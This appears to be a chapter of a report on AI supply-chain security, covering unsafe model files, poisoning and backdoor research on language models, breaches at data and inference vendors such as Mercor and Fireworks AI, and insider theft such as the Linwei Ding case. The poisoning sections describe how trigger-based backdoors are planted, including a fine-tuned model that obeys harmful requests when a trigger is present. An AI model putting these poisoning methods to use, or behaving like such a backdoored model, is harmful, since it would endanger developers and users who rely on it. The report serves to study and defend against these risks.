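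Siddiq and colleagues don't present any of these findings as confirmed malware. Careless code is also a poor guide to malicious code, because a capable attacker would try to make their code look ordinary. The study is better evidence of how much unreviewed code people agree to run, sometimes without realising it. In more than 600 online discussions about the trust option, the researchers found many users who thought it only let the software read a model's description.

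The files that come with a model can also change its answers without changing its weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026), the attacker alters the script that prepares a user's question and tidies up the model's answer. The script changes the answer only if it finds matching values in a separate settings file, so a reviewer who reads either file alone is less likely to notice the attack. Arif and colleagues tried this with fifteen language and image models. Their demonstration also needs a secret key on the machine where the model runs, so an attacker would have to put the key there as well as persuade someone to download the files.

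### How far flagged models spread

A dangerous file on a hub does harm only when someone uses it. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) across 5,040 projects. Another 1,239 web apps hosted by Hugging Face referred to flagged models, and developers had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones.

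One example is a small model that judges whether text is positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads despite a warning that its file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 projects and 82 web apps. People had trained 24 more models from it, only four of which used the safetensors format.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the projects to see how programmers load flagged models. In the recurring patterns, the code never checked where a model came from or whether somebody had altered it. They found 533 places where a program would load, without protection, a file flagged for pickle-style problems. In 261 of these, the programmer had left out or switched off a safeguard available in the loading software.

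These numbers measure possible exposure, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that anyone was attacked. A model's name can appear in code that never runs. The name they found most often belongs to a test model from Hugging Face, which developers mostly use in automated checks. The flags also come from the kind of scanner that gave false alarms in Digregorio and colleagues' test. The evidence that developers load models without checking them is much stronger than the evidence for how many of those 16,977 models are malicious.

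Large AI developers may be more careful than the average GitHub project, but their researchers still have to load a new open model on some machine to compare it with their own. What an attacker could gain then depends mostly on what else that machine can access.

### Hidden behaviours learned from data

A model can be dangerous even if its file is in a safe format and comes without code. In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training data to change what the model learns. To create a backdoor, they write examples in which a trigger, usually an odd phrase, comes just before the behaviour they want. The model learns to connect the two and otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

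An attacker can add such examples through the public web, without access to the developer's computers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to do it. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Other datasets include periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. If a malicious edit is online when somebody makes the copy, it stays in the dataset even after editors remove it from the site. Reviewers for a leading security conference concluded that an attacker could poison a substantial part of a dataset this way at a reasonable cost.

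Developers can't read everything they train on, so they may not notice data planted to create a backdoor. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The finding shows what can go unnoticed in a dataset of that size, though the material wasn't a backdoor.

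#### How many documents does it take?

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text, and a fixed share of it soon becomes too much for an attacker to supply. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

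Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

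Each poisoned document started with a snippet of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but it was no harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

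Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Phrases that resembled the trigger didn't cause the switch, so a tester who guessed roughly the right words could still miss the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

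An attacker who wants to do serious damage would want the model to produce coherent, harmful output rather than gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested this only in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that included harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with harmful answers. The resulting model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and generally refused them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They repeated some of these experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service.

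Paid data workers are a separate route of attack because they can sometimes write a company's fine-tuning examples, which someone who can only edit web pages can't do. The gibberish experiments stopped after pretraining, the long first stage on web text, so they don't show whether 250 web pages could make a finished chatbot obey harmful requests. Fine-tuning might remove such a backdoor, or the backdoor might survive because developers wouldn't know to train against its trigger.

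The researchers also made the attack easier by putting the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would first have to get through the developer's filters. A filter for low-quality text might well remove a page with hundreds of random tokens. Pages that teach a subtler behaviour could read like normal writing and be harder to catch.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger training sets. The largest in the study had 260 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5's had more than 10 trillion, nearly 40 times as many. The result held across the range that Souly and colleagues tested, which is a reason to expect it to continue, but 250 documents has not been shown to be enough for today's largest models.

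If the pattern continues, larger models may be easier targets. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) argues that as the training set grows, the attacker's work stays the same but there are more places to hide the poisoned data. It also demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. A company that used such a model to sort its alerts could miss an intruder who knew the trigger.

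### Why nobody can check a model by training it again

A good way to catch tampering in ordinary software is to rebuild the program from its public source code and compare the result with the published version. The comparison uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the build process is designed to give identical results every time, a different hash means that something went wrong.

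Customers can't check an AI model for tampering by retraining it and comparing the weights. Suppose a company publishes a model with its data and training code, and a customer suspects that an intruder interfered with the training. The customer rents the same type of chips, repeats the whole run and gets different weights. The weights would differ if an intruder had altered the original, but they would also differ if nobody had interfered with either run, so the customer can't tell which happened.

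Honest runs differ partly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but training uses thousands of chips, and the order in which they add numbers varies from run to run. These small differences build up over millions of steps. A new driver or a different version of the training software can also change the numbers.

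Cesarano and Monperrus call this the verifiability gap. A hash can show that a downloaded model is the same file the developer published, which rules out a swap along the way, but it can't show how the developer made the file. Reading the weights doesn't reveal that either, because nobody can work out a model's full behaviour from billions of numbers.

A digital signature shows only who signed a model, so a signed model can still carry an attack. An attacker who controls the training cluster can plant a backdoor and let the company's own systems sign the result. More detailed attestations, which record how a model was produced, have the same weakness if the attacker controls the system that writes the record.

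Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing the part of model development that nobody can check. Some steps, such as preparing the data or converting the finished model to another format, can give identical results every time, so an outsider could repeat them and compare hashes. That would leave only the training run, where researchers might measure how much untampered runs vary and look for models outside that range. This check could still miss a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase may look normal on every test that doesn't include the phrase.

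Even repeating a training run exactly wouldn't reveal poisoned data. If the 250 documents were in the dataset from the start, a customer who repeated the run would get the same weights, including the backdoor.

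## What do data contractors and other vendors see, and what happens when one is breached?

AI developers send a lot of private material to outside companies that label data, host code and chat, analyse web traffic, run models and test them before release. An attacker who breaks into one of these vendors can read what the developer sent it and use any keys the developer gave it. The developer's own security staff may see nothing unusual.

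### What each vendor holds

Data contractors recruit people to write questions and sample answers, or to judge a model's answers. The instructions these people receive reveal what the developer is doing. Suppose a developer wants its next model to be better at tax law, so it orders 5,000 hard tax problems, each with a marking scheme that lists what a good answer must contain. Anyone who reads the order learns where the developer thinks its current model is weak. The marking schemes may be worth more, because a developer can use them to score a model's answers during training. As part of the training method, they are then a kind of algorithmic insight, and each one might fit on a page. A thief who also gets the finished problems can train on them without paying the experts who wrote them.

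Contractors can hide some of this from their workers. Mercor, one of the largest, does not tell its recruits whose AI they are training, according to Futurism. This limits what a worker can reveal, but it does little against someone who steals data from the contractor's own systems, which must include some record of what each client ordered.

Code-hosting and chat companies can hold all of a developer's unpublished research. Data contractors use these services too, so a developer's plans can end up in a chat workspace that the developer doesn't control.

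Analytics firms usually hold much less. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used on the website where programmers manage their access to its models. The data included names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. OpenAI said that the attacker got no chats, passwords or keys, but the data could still help someone send its customers convincing fake emails. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on November 9, but OpenAI couldn't see exactly what had been copied until Mixpanel gave it the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

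Companies that measure the quality of AI products often need keys to the models behind those products. Braintrust, one such company, discovered on May 4, 2026 that hackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts. SecurityWeek reported that the account probably gave the hackers access to keys that customers had stored with Braintrust. The company told customers to replace their keys.

Inference providers run models on their own or rented computers and charge customers for the answers, so they handle the customers' questions. Some also train custom models, so they hold the customers' training data and the resulting weights too.

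Outside testers use a model before its public release to look for dangerous abilities. A tester who only sends questions to the model over the internet can't simply copy its weights. But someone who broke into the tester's account could use the unreleased model and might find a list of its weaknesses in the test results.

Rival labs may hire the same tester. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August 2026 that incidents disclosed that summer at the three companies involved the same testing firm. This doesn't establish that the firm was to blame for any of them. But a testing firm that sets up its tests incorrectly may repeat the mistake at every lab that hires it.

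Data contractors also concentrate risk. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). A thief who wanted the training plans of all three would normally have to get past three security teams, but one break-in at a shared contractor might be enough. A developer can split its orders among several contractors so that each sees only part of the plan, but it then has more contractors to check, and a thief has more places to find some of its work.

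### The Mercor breach, March 2026

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to write and check training material. It handles more than $2 million in payments a day, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, according to teiss.

Mercor's breach began with the tampered LiteLLM releases of March 24, 2026. A week later the company confirmed to TechCrunch that the attack had affected it. Mercor was the first organisation to say publicly that it had been hit by TeamPCP's campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks on the internet. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had acted promptly to contain the problem, and that outside investigators were looking into it.

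That is nearly all Mercor confirmed. It didn't say whether anyone had taken data from its systems, as TechInformed noted.

Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money to keep it private, made bigger claims. It listed Mercor on its leak site and claimed to have about four terabytes of the company's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. (The Record reported the claim as hundreds of gigabytes.) According to Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data*, the gang also advertised candidates' profiles, employers' data, keys and video interviews between AI systems and contractors. Hackread added that nobody had independently verified any of this, and that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had got the data. Mercor did not confirm that its breach was connected to the gang's claims.

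TechCrunch's journalists saw a sample that contained material referring to Slack data, what looked like records from a ticketing system, and videos that supposedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking to its workers. Futurism concluded that the theft "very likely exposed sensitive information" from Mercor's clients. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the sample as described doesn't establish it, because the videos would mostly expose the workers and a reference to Slack data doesn't show whose conversations the thieves had. Fortune was more careful and reported the exposure of clients' datasets and secret projects as an unconfirmed rumour.

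The four terabytes claimed to come from Mercor alone is far more than the 153 gigabytes in Hudson Rock's archive of data stolen from many companies in the LiteLLM attack. If Lapsus$ really had that much, somebody probably used stolen keys to go back in and copy more, or got in some other way.

The figure of 939 gigabytes is also far too large for ordinary source code. All the open-source code that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, including its dependencies, would take up roughly 16 gigabytes at about 40 characters a line. Either Lapsus$ exaggerated, or Mercor's code repositories also held a lot of other material, such as old versions, videos or, worst for Mercor's clients, datasets.

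#### Meta's pause and the lawsuits

The magazine Wired reported in early April that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated. The pause doesn't show that Meta had lost anything, since a cautious client would do the same before it knew. In Futurism's view, the clients worried most that rival labs would learn how they train their models. Neither Futurism nor Social Media Today reports a similar pause by OpenAI or Anthropic.

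By mid-April Mercor's contractors had filed five lawsuits over the breach. They accused the company of violating privacy and consumer protection laws, and said it might have leaked their Social Security numbers and addresses. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct, lists recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the data allegedly exposed.

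A class action in Northern California also challenged Mercor's business practices. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared what it collected with clients. They also say it used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor said it would "strongly dispute the speculative claims", and these remain allegations.

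The claim about monitoring matters for AI secrets as well as privacy, because a screenshot of someone writing tax problems for a client is likely to include the client's instructions. If Mercor stored such screenshots, it was building up a second copy of its clients' material, perhaps in a system nobody had thought of as holding trade secrets.

The claim about other companies' material concerns a leak in the opposite direction, where a professional brings an employer's documents to a side job and the documents end up in a model.

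As of April 23, the number of people affected was still not public, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). Mercor had by then confirmed only an intrusion connected to LiteLLM. The loss of its clients' training methods, which would matter most to AI developers, was still an allegation.

### Could a data worker change what a model learns?

Contractors' workers produce training data, so in principle they can tamper with it as well as leak it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining. A worker who wrote ten examples a day would produce that many in five working weeks, though planting a harmful backdoor during a commercial model's fine-tuning may take quite a different number.

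Getting poisoned examples into a model is harder. If a second person checks the work, they might overlook a recurring odd phrase but should notice the harmful answer that follows it. The developer may also filter or rewrite the examples. A worker who doesn't know which company ordered the data can't easily find out which product to try the trigger on or whether the attack succeeded. Workers who only rank answers have even less influence, because the developer combines their rankings with those of many other people.

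An intruder who controlled the contractor's systems would face fewer of these obstacles. They could alter examples after reviewers had approved them and attribute the changes to many different workers. They could also alter a marking scheme that the developer uses to score thousands of answers. One changed line could then reward the same bad habit each time, and a reviewer who looked only at the questions would miss it.

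There is little evidence that anyone has altered data this way. Social Media Today wrote that the Mercor breach could have compromised data integrity, but it gave no evidence of altered data, and the reported claims by Lapsus$ are about data it copied. This is only weakly reassuring, because a saboteur, unlike an extortion gang, would want to keep the attack secret from the victim.

A developer that suspected tampering could compare the data it received with backups from before the break-in, if the contractor had kept any. The comparison would reveal later changes to the files, but not poisoned examples written by a worker before the backup, because the backup would contain them too.

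### The Fireworks AI incident, October 2026

Fireworks AI is an inference provider that runs open models for other companies. It also helps customers such as Uber and Shopify train and serve their own models. In July 2026, when investors valued it at $17.5 billion, Fireworks AI (2026) said it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

On October 6, Fireworks AI discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's summary of the companies' notices, Fireworks first said that the intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that the customers had stored as secrets. At the time, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached anyone's models, datasets or questions.

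Fireworks revised this description on November 9, after bringing in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. They had found that the intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and "incomplete model weights".

Fireworks also described a second break-in, which came through one of its own vendors. On October 23, a cloud company that hosted its research machines had a security incident. The next day the attacker used this to get into the machines, run their own job and reach more customer data. Bloomberg's sources said the attackers had gained access to tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

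The phrase "incomplete model weights" could mean part of a file, which would probably be useless for running the model, or a checkpoint from a model still in training, which a thief might well be able to run. Press reports generally took it in the second sense. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* refers to "incomplete AI models". In either case, an intruder reached customers' weights by attacking their vendor. Given what Fireworks sells, these were probably customised open models, which are much less valuable than a frontier developer's secret weights.

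Fireworks hasn't explained how the attacker got the first credentials. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* says they belonged to an employee, while other accounts describe them only as internal.

#### Uber

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use. On October 7 the attacker entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read data from drivers' licences, according to David's summary of the notice Uber filed with state authorities. Gil instead describes the environment as Uber's account with Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off, perhaps because the attacker looked like a vendor doing routine work.

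Fireworks had found the misuse the day before, but didn't tell Uber until October 9. Uber then cut its data connections with Fireworks, and on October 13 it determined that the attacker had accessed drivers' personal information. Notices in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island cover 7,870 people. Uber hasn't published a national total and says it hasn't found any misuse of the data.

#### Cursor

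The attacker got much further at Cursor, a company owned by SpaceX that makes an AI code editor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies used to share data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the attack started when Fireworks exposed this key.

The key gave read-only access to a storage area holding records of sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025, from people who had not turned on its privacy mode. Some of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker used these to get into online tools that Cursor uses to run its business, and found archived code, usage figures, some customer support data, and more credentials that customers had sent to support staff.

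One of the stolen credentials allowed its holder to publish to Cursor's extension marketplace, where users get add-ons for the editor. On October 29 the attacker used it to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension "directly on the cache" that serves the marketplace, according to a Cursor statement quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The altered copies stayed up for about 11 hours.

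The altered extension collected details of the user's computer and tried to give the attacker permanent remote access. Cursor's *Security notice* reported at most 5,000 affected users. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* quoted the company as saying that an important step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. The attacker hadn't compromised Anthropic's genuine extension, but people who wanted an Anthropic product got malware because of a theft at a vendor of the company that distributed the altered version.

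According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the exposed session records came from under 0.05% of Cursor's users, and the exposed keys affected under 0.01% of its customers. Cursor's percentages are a good measure of how many people have to change their passwords, but not of the danger, since the attacker needed only a few working keys to reach the next system. Cursor accepted part of the responsibility, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

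#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify its customers' AI chats for its Insights feature. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the company learned in stages what it had lost.

On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of its data. Notion investigated and found only artificial test data. It still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on November 4 it deleted everything it had stored there. But on November 6 Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset, which contained chat transcripts.

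The breach affected under 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. But people may have typed names and passwords into the chats, so Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any credentials they had pasted in.

#### Why thieves wanted an inference provider

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three cases. The theft from Uber happened more than two weeks before the second break-in at Fireworks, so it must have resulted from the first. The notices are less clear about Cursor and Notion.

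Fireworks blamed a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking, which means selling stolen access to language models and leaving the victims to pay for the usage. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to the best models, according to Google researchers cited in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers ran up nearly a million dollars in charges for a victim in under eight hours.

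Vendors that store many customers' keys are therefore attractive even to thieves with no interest in AI research. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame one group for all the incidents. The attack on Fireworks shows that a group apparently looking for keys can also reach datasets and weights. It is unknown whether anyone has tried to sell those datasets or weights.

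Customers have little time to react. Wiz traced two companies whose keys had leaked through one of these platforms, and in both cases somebody tested the key within 30 minutes. Large-scale use began days later, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours at one company. Replacing the keys before then would have prevented most of the cost, but a customer can only do that if it knows about the theft, and Fireworks took three days to tell Uber.

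## How have employees and planted hires taken AI secrets?

In most of the cases so far, the attacker first had to steal a password or key, but a company gives its employees one on their first day. A researcher at an AI developer may need to read training code, internal documents and experiment results. Such a person can give that access away by accident, sell it or surrender it under threat, or may have taken the job to pass it on.

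### How outsiders reach the staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several routes that go through people. The simplest is bribery, in which an outsider offers an employee money or a much better job in return for documents or a login. In extortion, the outsider threatens to reveal something damaging or to hurt the employee or a relative. Seduction means starting a romantic or sexual relationship with the employee and then exploiting their trust or their fear that someone will find out.

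An outsider can also send someone to apply for a job, which RAND calls candidate placement. The person who gets the job is a planted hire. Outsiders can also put pressure on an organisation rather than on one employee. A government might, for example, make access to a company's technology a condition of doing business in its country.

Former employees are attractive targets because they know how things work and their old employer can no longer monitor their computers. A skilled questioner can also coax information out of someone in conversation. For example, a stranger at a conference might tell an engineer, wrongly, that a certain training method never works on large models. The engineer may correct the stranger out of professional pride and never realise that the stranger was seeking information.

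Careless employees can leak secrets even when nobody is trying to trick them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference talks and social events among the major risks, and say that technical controls alone can't deal with them. For example, a researcher who complains to a friend about wasting three months on an idea can save the friend's employer from trying it too.

A self-interested employee wants money, a better position or a company of their own, and may start copying files before any outsider has asked. A coerced employee may have been loyal for years until a stranger threatened their parents, so a background check at hiring would have found nothing, while a planted hire has prepared for that check.

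All the cases below involve people who acted out of self-interest or got their jobs under false identities. This doesn't show that blackmail and seduction are rare, because blackmail victims have good reasons to keep quiet and intelligence services have no reason to sue.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the clusters that train large AI models, including the software that divides the work between thousands of chips. He worked with Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), and could read internal documents on how Google designed and configured the systems that used each kind of chip.

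He had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that reported on his trial. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up looking for a chief technology officer. Prosecutors dated the first alleged theft to May 21.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets, 105 in all.

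According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the secrets covered the design of Google's chips, the software that lets them communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding therefore took know-how for building AI systems, not model weights, and he only had to move ordinary documents.

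#### Two companies in China

In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted but kept working at Google. In August the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two men planned a business that would build large clusters of AI chips. They pitched it to several Chinese investors, who turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and later set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and named a Google vice president he had never met as a reference. Prosecutors said Ding created the email account used to reply in the vice president's name. He had also downloaded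 a voice-changing program shortly before MiraclePlus was due to call the supposed vice president, though it is unclear whether the call took place.

That November, while still a Google employee, Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One slide included the claim "We developed Google's tens-of-thousands of cards compute platform" and a proposal to replicate and upgrade the platform for China.

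#### How Google missed it

Google had software meant to catch this kind of copying. It looked for signs such as the names of a document's authors or the internal folder it came from, but a member of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed those signs. The files that left the laptop looked like an employee's own notes, and some of them were, because Ding also used the app in his personal life.

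In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some contained information about other employees, and the security team suspected he might be planning to hire colleagues away. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files and would never use them, and the investigator closed the case.

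Ding took the call in China at one in the morning. He had asked an intern to swipe his badge from time to time so that Google's records would show him at the office. His laptop's IP address would have revealed that he was abroad, but Google didn't compare it with the badge records. The intern testified that staff often swiped badges for each other after Google told them to return to the office, and that she hadn't known about Ding's start-up.

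Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, 2023. Google learned about his presentation in Beijing a few days later, through a tip from outside the company. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Google suspended his access within about an hour of the tip, and the next morning he came to the office on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop. FBI agents searched his house on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

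According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Google found 66 of the files Ding had uploaded by itself, accepted his explanation, and discovered the rest when somebody told it where to look. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the first upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft.

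#### What the court decided about China

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. The final indictment divided the secrets into seven categories and charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each. Economic espionage also requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

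Ding argued before the trial that the espionage law couldn't apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law has no such requirement, despite the word "espionage" in its title, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors therefore had to show what Ding intended, but not that China had recruited or directed him.

On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation. An FBI official then said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The judge reviewed the evidence for this claim and rejected it.

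Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20.

The acquittal depended on the timing of the evidence. The charges covered uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but the best evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government came from autumn 2023. That November, he met a state-owned company in Shanghai about an investment and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker among his prospective customers. Around early December, he applied to a government programme that recruits talent from abroad, saying he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could treat those later plans as proof of what Ding had intended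 months earlier.

The prosecutors replied that the plan went back to May 2022 and that the December download was part of the same crime. But Chhabria said they hadn't argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences". The verdict might have been different if they had, so the acquittal is weaker evidence of Ding's innocence on this point than it first appears.

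Even so, the trial produced very little evidence of government involvement. Chhabria wrote that nothing indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give secrets to an official. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge saw in that autumn's events only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

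ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese industrial espionage and says talent programmes have led engineers to pass on secrets. Ding's case is poor evidence that a talent programme prompted the copying, because he applied to his more than seven months after the last upload in the charges. The programme may have given him a reason to use what he had already taken.

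Ding may also have been unable to build anything from the documents. An expert witness called it "very implausible" that someone could use the 105 documents to replicate the system, or even parts of it. The defence was paying him, but investors had raised a similar doubt in 2023, when one firm said Ding and Rongshu's chairman hadn't explained the technical details well enough. Still, documents can save a competent team a lot of time even if they aren't a complete set of instructions.

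#### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 to Google and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, and his lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

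Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In his August ruling, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). At the sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it systematic and brazen. Both descriptions fit parts of what Ding did. He copied documents for a year with some care, then advertised the result on a stage while still on Google's payroll.

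Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

On October 19 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given it seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Wire China reported that Ding signed an investment agreement giving MiraclePlus a 7% stake, but that doesn't prove MiraclePlus paid. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The US government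 can impose sanctions without a jury verdict, so they add no proof that China's government was involved in the theft.

### Engineers who leave for a rival

Employees can take secrets to domestic companies as well as foreign ones. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, later became an executive at Uber. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets from the project, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He also had to pay a $95,000 fine and more than $750,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

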